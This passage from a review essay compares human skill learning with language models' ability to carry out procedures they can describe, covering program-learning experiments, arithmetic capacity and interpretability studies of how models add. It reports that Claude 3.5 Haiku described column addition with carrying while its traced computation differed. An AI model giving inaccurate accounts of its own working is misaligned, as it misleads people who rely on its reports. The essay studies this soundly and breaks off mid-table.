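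In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (Liu, Crump and Logan, 2010), skilled typists judged the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. One group had to imagine the keyboard, another could look at it, and a third typed the two letters before answering. The group that imagined the keyboard was slower and less accurate than both of the others. So typing the letters helps typists answer a question that is hard to answer from memory, perhaps because they notice where their fingers went.

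Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports from the same research that novice typists don't seem to learn the key locations in the first place. If that is right, skilled typists didn't forget the layout, and they never had a full explanation that could become outdated. This also conflicts with the simplest version of the theory that skills begin as stated facts, since people can apparently learn to find keys without first being able to say where they are.

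Teachers of scientific research rely heavily on what experienced researchers say about their own work. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, compared researchers' explanations with what they did. Psychology researchers with varying amounts of expertise designed simulated experiments, analysed the data and explained how they were solving the problems. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and inaccurate statements were more frequent where people did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the situation. This is a reason not to treat an expert's account as a record of their method. However, the study does not show that researchers' accounts get worse as they gain experience, or that the accounts were once correct.

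In Allen's study, people sorted imaginary animals into categories and often misclassified new animals that looked like practised ones from the opposite category. When Allen asked what had caused their mistakes, fewer than half considered that this resemblance might have been responsible, even when they had been aiming for accuracy. Allen took this as a sign that memories of particular animals can affect people's answers without their knowing.

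These participants could usually tell that they had broken the rule, but many could not explain why. Among the human experiments, this comes closest to a changed procedure with an unchanged explanation, because practice had introduced an influence that many participants left out of their explanations. Still, it is harder to say what caused an error than to say which steps one took. A person could correctly report trying to count the features and still not know why they miscounted.

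### Reports that match the method

Rickard's participants, who practised an invented arithmetic operation, could apparently report a change of method as it happened. Response times for answers they said they had calculated followed a different curve from those for answers they said they had remembered. If they had kept reporting the taught method out of habit, their response times would not have differed in this way between the two kinds of report.

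In Logan's alphabet task, several people said they had memorised the hardest equations on purpose, which also fits the sudden improvement on those equations. Siegler cites his earlier work with Jenkins as evidence that children as young as five can give valid reports of how they have just solved a problem, and that asking them doesn't change how they solve it.

In these tasks, people answered within seconds and the experimenter asked about their method straight away. The methods also differed in ways people could notice. Someone who works out 4 # 17 has 13 and then 14 in mind before reaching 31, whereas someone who remembers the answer has only 31. Implicit adaptation of a movement provides no such intermediate results. A passing resemblance between two animals doesn't either, which may be why people find the resemblance hard to report.

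People's explanations therefore do not always stay fixed when their procedures change. After children discovered the cancelling shortcut, most still described the old method for only a few problems. Adults who switched from calculating to remembering seem to have reported the switch accurately. An explanation is more likely to stay wrong when the change involves something the person never attended to, or when someone asks long afterwards and the person has to reconstruct what they did.

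Generic descriptions might well stay fixed for much longer, but these experiments don't test that. Beilock and Carr compared different golfers instead of following the same ones as they learned. Rickard, like Siegler and Stern, asked about particular answers, so someone in Rickard's experiment could have recited the taught calculation perfectly on the last day while answering every problem from memory. A direct test would ask people at intervals throughout practice both how the task is done and how they had just done it.

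## Can a language model learn to carry out a procedure from its written description?

A language model may recite a method that it has never used, so a difference between the method it recites and the one it uses does not by itself show drift. Researchers first have to show that the description once guided the model's answers.

Some early evidence came in 2023 from Lukas Berglund and colleagues, whose models could imitate simple characters after fine-tuning on descriptions of them. They called this out-of-context reasoning, which *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) explains as recalling facts from training that are not in the prompt. But many different replies would fit a character description. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025, revised 2026), Cook, Sapora and colleagues set a stricter test, in which most of the descriptions were computer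 programs that specify exactly what to do with an input. "Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust each of a model's weights.

### Learning the text and learning the behaviour

Cook and colleagues generated 1,000 short functions in the programming language Python and gave them made-up names. One of them was:

```
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
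    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

This function doubles its input and removes any minus sign, so the Blaankle of −3 is 6. A model could learn to write out the function, or to work out its result for a given input. Each ability has its own loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

declarative loss = −log p(s | c)

execution loss = −log p(y | c, x)

Here s is the text of the function, c is the wording that refers to it, x is an input and y is the solution for that input. Each loss is small when the model gives the right text a high probability. With natural logarithms, the execution loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The declarative loss doesn't involve an input, so a model could recite Blaankle perfectly and still be unable to use it.

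In the main experiments, the models trained on the text of 200 functions but saw solved examples for only 100 of them, with 30 examples each. The test questions were about the 100 undemonstrated functions, and the text of those functions was not in the prompt. Cook and colleagues tried two training orders:

| Order | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Text and solved examples of the demonstrated functions | Text of the undemonstrated functions |
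| Retroactive | Text of all the functions | Solved examples of the demonstrated functions |

In the proactive order, a model learns how program text relates to results before it is exposed to the test functions. In the retroactive order, it has already stored the test functions when it starts to practise on others.

### What the models could do

Before training, the models got none of the questions right, as expected with invented functions. Either stage of the proactive order alone produced little or no improvement. After both stages, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, answered 37% of the questions about undemonstrated functions correctly. Learning to predict an instruction therefore doesn't by itself teach a model to follow it, but it can once the model has learned from other examples how instructions relate to behaviour.

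The model saw no training examples of the undemonstrated functions being run, so it must have used their text to answer correctly. We need this evidence to support a claim of drift. It doesn't prove that the model carried out each line in order, because a model that removed the minus sign from −3 before doubling it would also answer 6.

The models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps, although the larger ones could sometimes answer without them. They could also apply one function to the result of another when they had learned the two separately. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, managed some of these combinations without written steps, while the smaller models failed. In every case, the models were less reliable than when they had the program in the prompt.

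Training on the text of one new function worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of it. For a fair comparison, the models that learned from examples had also completed the first stage. That stage used about 3,000 solved examples, 30 for each of 100 functions, so the saving applies only to functions learned after it.

Cook and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate the functions into prose, so that a Blaankle became a process that doubles a value and returns the absolute value of the result. Models learned better from code than from prose, though the difference was smaller for larger models. Prose may be more ambiguous, or the models may have had more training in reasoning from code. *Think with Skills* (2026) addresses this difficulty by training models to turn a prose instruction into pseudocode, an outline in the style of a program, before they carry it out.

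The requests that introduced each program also had to vary. The training data used 20 templates for them, such as "I need a Python implementation that does" followed by the problem.

The method also worked outside programming. Cook and colleagues invented 200 grammars, which differed in rules such as whether the verb comes before the subject and whether adjectives follow nouns. Models saw the rules of all 200, but example sentences for only half. A parser, a program that checks sentences against a grammar, then checked what the models wrote. After only one stage of the proactive order, models followed the grammars they had seen no examples of about as often as random strings of words would. After both stages they did far better, without writing any intermediate steps. The retroactive order helped less.

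The results were less clear with real programming problems from the website LeetCode. Models could already solve many of these before the experiment, and the proactive order improved their performance further. The retroactive order did no better than practice on the demonstrated programs alone, so it provides no evidence that models used the stored text of the other programs.

### Descriptions against lopsided examples

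A model that learns a method from examples may pick up their biases. A shift cipher, for instance, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The rule is the same for every shift, but a shift of 13 is especially common on the web. Cook and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o on three newly invented variants of standard ciphers, using either code for the ciphers or examples in which some shifts appeared much more often than others.

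The models that learned from examples did worse on some shifts than on others. The models that learned from the code varied much less across shifts, and the models that had both the code and the uneven examples did best. A description can thus correct a bias in the examples, and the examples help the model apply the description.

In Allen and Brooks's experiments, by contrast, the examples led people to break the rule. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the cipher test measured accuracy across shifts rather than on items that misleadingly resembled earlier examples.

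Even the models that learned from code were more accurate with very small and very large shifts, which replace a letter with one near it in the alphabet. A computer running the code would be equally accurate at every shift. But a person counting through the alphabet would also make more mistakes over longer distances, so the pattern doesn't show that the models ignored the rule.

### Is this how people turn instructions into skills?

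The retroactive order looks like the sequence in Anderson's theory, and Cook and colleagues describe its second stage as converting declarative knowledge into procedural knowledge. They also found that models learned faster through reinforcement learning than by imitating solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model wrote its own answers and scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that wasn't in the required format. Models that imitated solutions tended to memorise the demonstrated cases first and only later improved on the undemonstrated functions.

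The two cases differ in what the learner practises. In ACT-R, people compile an instruction by using it. The language models became able to use Blaankle by practising other functions, without running Blaankle in training. They seem to have learned a general way of using programs they had stored. The closest equivalent in ACT-R is its set of general rules for following instructions, but the simulated learner has those from the start.

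A model that writes out each step of Blaankle may be recalling the function and working through it, as a beginner would. The models did worse when they answered without writing out the steps, which is closer to using a compiled procedure.

In ACT-R, compilation adds a rule and leaves the stored instruction unchanged. But a language model uses the same weights to recite a procedure and to carry it out, so training that improves execution could also change what the model recites.

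*InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of whether models can apply the methods of famous investors, applies Anderson's theory to language models more strictly. It argues that models can't reliably acquire procedures from text, because compilation requires active use. The poor results from instruction text alone partly support this. But models at least sometimes learned to execute the undemonstrated functions, which they had seen only in text. Active use of each procedure evidently isn't necessary if the model has practised similar ones.

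### The argument that reciting and doing are separate

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that training on next-token prediction keeps a model's ability to describe a procedure separate from its ability to carry it out. In the main example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. It answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. GPT-4o made the same mistake. Yet both models gave a correct general method, lining up the decimal points and comparing the digits from left to right. Claude Sonnet 4 even illustrated the method with the same two numbers and concluded correctly that 9.90 is greater.

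Zhang calls this computational split-brain syndrome, and argues that a sentence explaining multiplication and a line such as "56 × 76 = 4256" are both text for the model to predict. Training rewards the model for completing each one but doesn't require it to use the explanation when it completes the calculation. On this account, the model therefore learns two separate skills, and the wording of a question determines which one it uses.

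As evidence, Zhang wrote out each of 250 arithmetic problems as an explanation of the method, as a bare equation, and as a sentence that described a practical situation and included the answer. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, represented each text as a list of numbers, and Zhang compared these lists. The explanations formed one cluster, well away from the equations and the practical sentences, which were closer to each other.

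This result only weakly supports the argument. Explanations also differ from equations in length, vocabulary and style, any of which could put them in separate clusters. Even if a model represents a rule and a calculation differently, the rule can still influence the calculation. A stronger test would change the activations that represent the rule and see whether the model's calculations changed too. Zhang also cautions that t-SNE, the method used to map the clusters, may not capture all the relevant structure.

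The decimal error has other possible explanations. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to how models split numbers into tokens. If 9.11 becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", a model may end up comparing 11 with 9. Zhang points out that 9.11 also appears in text as a date and a version number, and found that Llama 2 continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy". *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a similar error, over 9.8 and 9.11, depends on the format of the question. In each of these accounts, the model may be misreading the numbers rather than unable to use the rule.

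Models also differ in how well they compare numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on comparing numbers written in different notations. The best of the models with 7 or 8 billion weights was right 70% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right more than 92% of the time. Accuracy tended to be higher in models whose early layers represented the numbers more clearly, as measured by probes. This suggests that at least some of the errors come from how a model represents numbers.

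The experiments by Cook and colleagues contradict the claim that next-token prediction can't connect a description with its execution. In the second stage of the proactive order, the models only predicted the text of new functions, and afterwards they could execute some of them. The results were close to these when Cook and colleagues mixed all the material into a single stage and repeated the undemonstrated functions often enough in varied wording. This weakens an objection Zhang could raise, that ordinary training isn't so carefully ordered. Cook and colleagues also cite work by Laura Ruis and others, who found that general procedures in ordinary training text, such as code, strongly influenced how models solved particular problems.

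Zhang is right that models often use what they have learned less flexibly than one might expect. One example is another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained models on 1,000 invented statements of the form "A is B". The models answered questions in the trained direction almost perfectly but got only 7% right in the reverse direction. Rickard's participants had a similar difficulty when a practised problem appeared in its other form, but they could go back to the taught calculation.

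Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, found that two newer OpenAI models sometimes named the right strategy but failed to carry it out. The models answered three questions about competing shops, 27 times in total for each version of the prompt. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 29.6% of its answers and never applied it correctly. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, identified the principle in 37.0% and applied it correctly in 18.5%.

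When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to state the principles, make predictions and then decide, it identified the right principle and carried out the right procedure at the same rate, 25.9%. Singh concludes that this closed the gap, but the rates became equal partly because the model identified the right principle less often. Singh also lists a remaining gap of 14.8%, which presumably counts answers that identified the principle but failed to apply it. If so, the model must have carried out the right procedure without identifying the principle just as often.

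### Is exact calculation beyond these networks?

Zhang also makes the stronger claim that no setting of the weights could make this type of network calculate exactly, so it has to store patterns instead. Part of the argument is that a layer built from straight-line segments can't multiply two arbitrary numbers exactly. But a model writing an answer only has to give the right digit the highest probability. It can also multiply long numbers one digit at a time, as pupils do with a memorised times table, so it can use stored patterns while following a method. Zhang is also wrong that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates with fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Complexity theorists showed decades ago that multiplication belongs to this class.

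*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote new weights for multiplication into two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. Claude Code could run the models only on numbers of up to 6 digits, but both scored 100.0% on a sealed test with numbers of 13 to 20 digits. Versions trained on examples scored 0.5% and 0.4%.

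The agent added components to the networks, some of which calculate with extra precision, so these aren't quite standard models. It also had a manual describing designs that had worked before. The result shows that a network of broadly this type can multiply long numbers accurately, but not that ordinary training would produce the necessary weights. The versions trained on examples scored poorly, which suggests that finding the weights through training is much harder.

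Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, got exact results from training by having a model carry out only one step at a time. An ordinary program lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model three cells, and the model supplies a digit, a carry and the next operation. Only 2,446 such views can arise. Qwen3.5-0.8B handled 12 of them correctly before training and all of them afterwards. A computer-checked proof shows that a model that is right on every view makes no mistakes on numbers of any length, provided the surrounding program works properly. The guarantee depends on hiding earlier steps from the model, because if the model can read them, no finite number of tests can rule out an error on a longer problem.

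Large models have also become much better at arithmetic without special weights. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers and write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew towards 100 digits, and most models already got a noticeable share wrong at 20 digits. By the end of October 2026, Mohsenvand had tested newer models on 220 problems, made up of sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

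Mohsenvand's test used newer models, but it also differed in allowing up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. Zhang sees written steps as working around a network's limits without removing them. That is reasonable if the claim is about what a network can do before it writes anything. But a person who needs paper to multiply two 20-digit numbers can still follow the method, and so, in the same sense, can a model that needs written steps.

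### When a model loses its place in the instructions

A model may also fail to follow a procedure that is in front of it. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models an arithmetic procedure and two starting numbers. One five-step procedure was:

- S₃ = S₁ + S₂
- S₄ = S₃ − S₂
- S₅ = S₄ ÷ S₂
- S₆ = S₅ × S₃
- S₇ = S₆ − S₄

If the starting numbers S₁ and S₂ are 6 and 2, the results are 8, 6, 3, 24 and 18. The last step needs the 6 from three steps earlier, so the model has to keep track of old results as well as do the arithmetic.

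On average, the models got 63% of five-step procedures right but only 20% of those with 95 steps. Their accuracy also fell when steps could refer further back. On longer procedures, they more often wrote out too few steps or gave no answer in the required form. They almost never reached the right answer after giving a wrong one.

These failures are not drift, because the models had no further training between the short procedures and the long ones.

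Some errors had causes other than losing track of the steps. The models did much better on procedures made up of addition or subtraction than on those made up of multiplication or division. Repeated multiplication could produce numbers with more than 190 digits, and the scoring required answers to match to three decimal places. Results also varied widely between models and tasks, which the averages don't show. If every step had the same chance of success, a 63% success rate on five-step procedures would imply about 91% per step, and almost no 95-step procedure would succeed.

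Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used easier arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Small differences in reliability have large effects on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps it can complete half the time is:

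H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model has a constant probability p of getting each step right, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without error when p is 0.99, and about 693 when p is 0.999. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, however, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the conversation contained, the more new errors the model made, apparently because it was continuing the pattern of the preceding text. People, by contrast, usually get better at a task by repeating it.

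Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. Reasoning also let them complete many more steps in one turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. Anyone looking for drift in a long task would therefore first need to check that the model can complete a task of that length with the instructions in its prompt.

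## Do language models add numbers by the method they describe?

When a user asks a language model for only a sum, the model answers without writing any steps, so researchers have to look for its method in its activations. Addition is the best-studied case in which they have done this and compared what they found with the method the model describes.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds two-digit numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding as two pathways, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit.

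The Anthropic researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using units called features, which are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. To learn what each feature responded to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when it was active. They then traced how features affected one another as the model completed 36 + 59:

1. Some features register the approximate size of each number, and others register its last digit.
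2. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for totals near 92.
3. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for totals ending in 5.
4. The two results together favour 95.

None of these steps carries a 1. The rough path works with each number as a whole, so its estimate already includes what the ones column contributes. In a simplified version of the method, the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate, so any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95. The real network also has a path of intermediate precision, which narrows the range further.

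The last-digit path is closer to what pupils learn, since it amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums. The network needs such a table because a feature adds up a contribution from each input and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose one feature detected every pair of digits that makes 5 in a single step. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the contributions from those two pairs have the same combined total as those from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also be active for at least one of these, even though they make 4 and 6. The model therefore first recognises particular pairs, then combines the pairs that have the same result.

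The researchers tested this account by changing features in the model. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number shut down the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the opposite. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 didn't quite fit this pattern, because it produced 91, and 6 + 6 would end in 2.

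The researchers also asked the model for a one-word answer to 36 + 59, and then asked how it had got the answer. It said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the features behind the 95 in this conversation too, and found the same ones as before. So being in a conversation had not made the model switch to the school method.

The reply is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no step that corresponds to the carry. They may have missed something, because their second network reproduced the model's calculations with an average error of about 22%, they grouped the features by hand, and they chose to present cases in which the method had worked well. The interventions are better evidence than the tracing alone, since they changed the original model's answers.

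### Rules of thumb and rotating dials

Earlier work on other models had also found no single procedure resembling column addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J perform the four basic operations. They used numbers that each model reads as one token, which in Llama3-8B means numbers up to 1,000.

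Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the correct answers, and that most of these neurons followed simple rules of thumb. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more probable. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number. Each raises the probability of 158 a little, and together they make it the most probable answer. The researchers called this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

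The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule, although they had defined those types by looking at patterns of activity. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on problems where that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because other rules also supported the right answer.

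Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described three models of similar size in a quite different way. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and looked first at how the models represent a number. The representation combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, with positions on four circles. On each circle, the number *a* has the angle:

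angle = 360° × a / T, where T is 2, 5, 10 or 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add two numbers by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with T = 10 are 216° and 324°, ignoring full turns. They add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

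To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced its activations for a number with the values their formula predicted. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations, so the formula accounts for most of their effect. They also found a helix for the total in later layers. But they could not find how the network turns the two numbers' helices into the helix of the total, which is the step where the addition happens, though they suspected it uses trigonometric identities. The helix of the total also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they acknowledged that the clock might be one of several methods working together.

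### Separate digits and successive layers

Baeumel and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that each handle one digit of the answer. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three-digit numbers, mostly in sums without carrying.

Baeumel and colleagues' main test was to copy activations from one sum into another. The model normally completes 347 + 231 with 578. When they copied in the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512, which makes 773, the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, copying the units group produced the intended answer in 51% of cases, the tens group in 33% and the hundreds group in 68.5%. The rates for the 70B model were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%, so these groups can't be the whole mechanism.

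Baeumel and colleagues also copied the activity of the units neurons from a sum with a carry, 347 + 415, where the units make 12. They copied it into 347 + 231, which normally gives 578. If the units neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. The model's probability shifted mostly to 572, which has the new last digit but no carry. They concluded that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. In the school method, by contrast, adding the units column gives both the digit to write down and the digit to carry.

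Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, studied the order in which information appears as LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct processes a sum. Probes could identify the form of the problem in the early and middle layers. They could first read carries and totals at around layers 16 to 19 of 32, but identified the individual digits of the total with high accuracy only after about layer 28. The correct answer first became the model's leading candidate between layers 23 and 31.

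Yan takes this sequence as evidence that the model calculates rather than remembers, and compares it with the way people add step by step. But carries and totals became readable at about the same depth, whereas a pupil has to work out the carry before the total. The test for totals was also easy, since each probe only had to distinguish ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509. Yan did not change the carry to see whether the model used it.

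### A graded carry in a newer model

Llama 3 reads and writes a three-digit number as one token, so it has to determine all three digits at once. Many newer models write one digit per token, starting from the left. A pupil who adds from the right already knows the carry when they reach each column, but these models have to predict it before they write the columns it comes from.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which had to add three 10-digit numbers. They found signs of two quantities familiar from school: the sum of the digits in the current column and the carry arriving from the right. But the carry seemed to be a matter of degree. They defined a carry potential, which adds up all the columns to the right and gives each one a tenth of the weight of the column before it. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column makes 14 and the units column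 makes 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is:

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential with some random error and then rounds down. They estimated that the error is typically about 0.05. The model would then almost never round a potential of 1.51 wrongly, because it is far from a whole number. If the potential is 0.98, however, the model should carry a 1 by mistake about 34% of the time. The model's mistakes clustered where the potential was near a whole number, as predicted, and the predicted curve fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80).

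In another test, Wen and colleagues pushed the model's final-layer activations from the typical state for a carry of 1 towards that for a carry of 2, and the next digit changed from 4 to 5. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two states already differed in the digit the model was about to write, so the push may have changed the digit directly. Stronger evidence comes from a correction based on separate readings of the column sum and the carry, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. When they supplied the true carry instead, the share rose to 96.0%, so most of the errors seem to come from estimating the carry wrongly.

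This is closer to column addition than the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it still differs from the method taught in school. A pupil finishes one column and carries a whole number to the next, whereas Qwen3-4B seems to estimate how close the remaining columns come to producing a carry.

### Do these accounts conflict?

| Account | Models | Numbers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size and last digit (Anthropic) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99 | Tracing and changing features |
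| Many rules of thumb (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Single tokens, up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | Switching off neurons |
| Rotation on a helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | 0 to 99 | Replacing activations with a formula |
| Separate digits (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Three digits | Copying activations between sums |
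| Order through the layers (Yan) | Mainly LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Mostly two to four digits | Probes |
| Column sum and graded carry (Wen and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Three 10-digit numbers | Probes and changed activations |

Two of the accounts disagree even though both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain all the disagreement. Much of it comes from describing the same activity at different levels. For example, a neuron that responds to even totals is one of the rules of thumb, but it also follows the circle with T = 2. Baeumel and colleagues found neurons of this kind among those for the units digit, and neurons for totals between 900 and 999 among those for the hundreds digit. They suggest that the rules of thumb may be parts of the digit groups. Similarly, the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same function as the circle with T = 10, and the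 rough path has the same function as the line and the largest circle.

The studies also broadly agree on where in the model the addition happens. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) analyses sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B and finds that components in layers 15 and 16 transfer information about the numbers to the end of the prompt, and that later layers compute the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar division between layers in the same model.

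The studies still differ in some ways. The Anthropic researchers found features that the circles don't account for, such as one for totals beginning with 9. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models have no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that they had learned one from ordinary text. That dispute is partly about what counts as an algorithm. How models handle carries is a more substantial question, and the answer may depend on whether a model writes whole numbers or single digits.

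The accounts may not agree on everything, but none of them shows a model using the school method of finishing the units column, carrying a 1 to the tens column and then finishing that. They cover small or older models, so they don't establish how the leading models of late 2026 add.

### Where the explanation and the procedure came from

The Anthropic researchers suggest, much as Zhang does, that the model separately learned to add and to explain addition. It could have learned the explanation from lessons in its training text, and its way of adding from sums that showed no working.

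Some of these sums don't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Predicting the year in references gives a model practice in adding, though references don't explain how to carry the 1.

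*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) analysed a one-layer network trained for addition and found that it handled the digits in separate, parallel streams. A network can therefore learn from sums, without reading about it, a procedure that partly resembles the school method. Deng et al. found in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that models learning multiplication first pick up shortcuts that depend on few of the digits, later add more complicated patterns, and never learn the standard method.

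Explanations of arithmetic may still have affected how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Cook and colleagues showed that a model can learn to perform a procedure from its text if it has practised similar ones. But nothing in the evidence suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku once added by carrying digits and later stopped.

The mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds is therefore not evidence of drift. An adult who adds by splitting up a number but says "carry the one" shows the same mismatch. But the adult spent years at school writing down carries, so their method has changed since then, whereas the model's abilities to add and to explain addition may have been unconnected from the start.

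To find out whether these rules of thumb replaced an earlier method, researchers have to examine the same model at earlier stages of training. Nikankin and colleagues did this with Pythia-6.9B, whose developers have published versions saved along the way. They analysed versions from step 23,000, the earliest that could do arithmetic well, to the final step, 143,000. The rules developed gradually, and those that lasted to the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the effect of all such rules in each earlier version. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. If the early versions had relied on a different method, their accuracy should have fallen less.

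So Pythia-6.9B seems to have improved a single way of calculating rather than switched methods. The analysis can't rule out that the model used a different method before step 23,000, although such a method would have produced few correct answers. The finding also may not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a different model with further training as an assistant.

### Which question did the model answer?

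The model's reply gives a valid method for adding the numbers, with the right digits and total, but it is wrong as an account of how the model added them. People also sometimes explain how a task is generally done when asked how they did it, as the expert golfers may have done when describing a putt.

The researchers asked about the particular answer, so the wording doesn't excuse the mistake. But people who ask for an explanation of a sum usually want to learn or check the method, and training text contains many replies written for that purpose. The model may have treated the question as a request for a demonstration. If so, the reply shows which kind of explanation the model tends to give, but not whether it could have given an accurate one.

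Other work suggests that models don't always just repeat the standard account when they describe how they work. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that models can misdescribe how they calculate, but found that when researchers altered a model's activations, its reports sometimes reflected the change correctly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that training can bring a model's explanations closer to what researchers find inside it.

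Even a model that describes its method accurately might not have observed its own calculation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can report its own tendencies correctly by recalling a fact about itself. For instance, a model trained on articles about Claude 3.5 Haiku might say that it combines a rough estimate with a last digit, whether or not it does.

A better test would be to ask the model both questions about many sums, then ask them again after researchers had suppressed one of the paths. If the model explained how it got a particular answer in the same way whichever path produced it, the explanation would be a general description of addition with the numbers filled in.

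## What method remains when a model's written steps are trained away?

Nobody knows whether Claude 3.5 Haiku ever added by carrying digits. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by teaching a model the method themselves. They train it to write out every step, then gradually train it to answer without writing any, and finally look inside the network to see how it gets the answer. This training, called internalization, is the closest machine counterpart to a person practising a taught method until they no longer need to write anything down.

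### Removing the steps

The usual procedure comes from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, illustrate it with 12 × 34. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) The model first learns to multiply 12 by 4 to get 48, multiply 12 by 30 to get 360, and add these to get a running sum of 408. The training examples then lose their steps from the left:

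| Stage | Training example |
|---|---|
| All steps | 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 (408) = 408 |
| Without the first product | 12 × 34 = 360 (408) = 408 |
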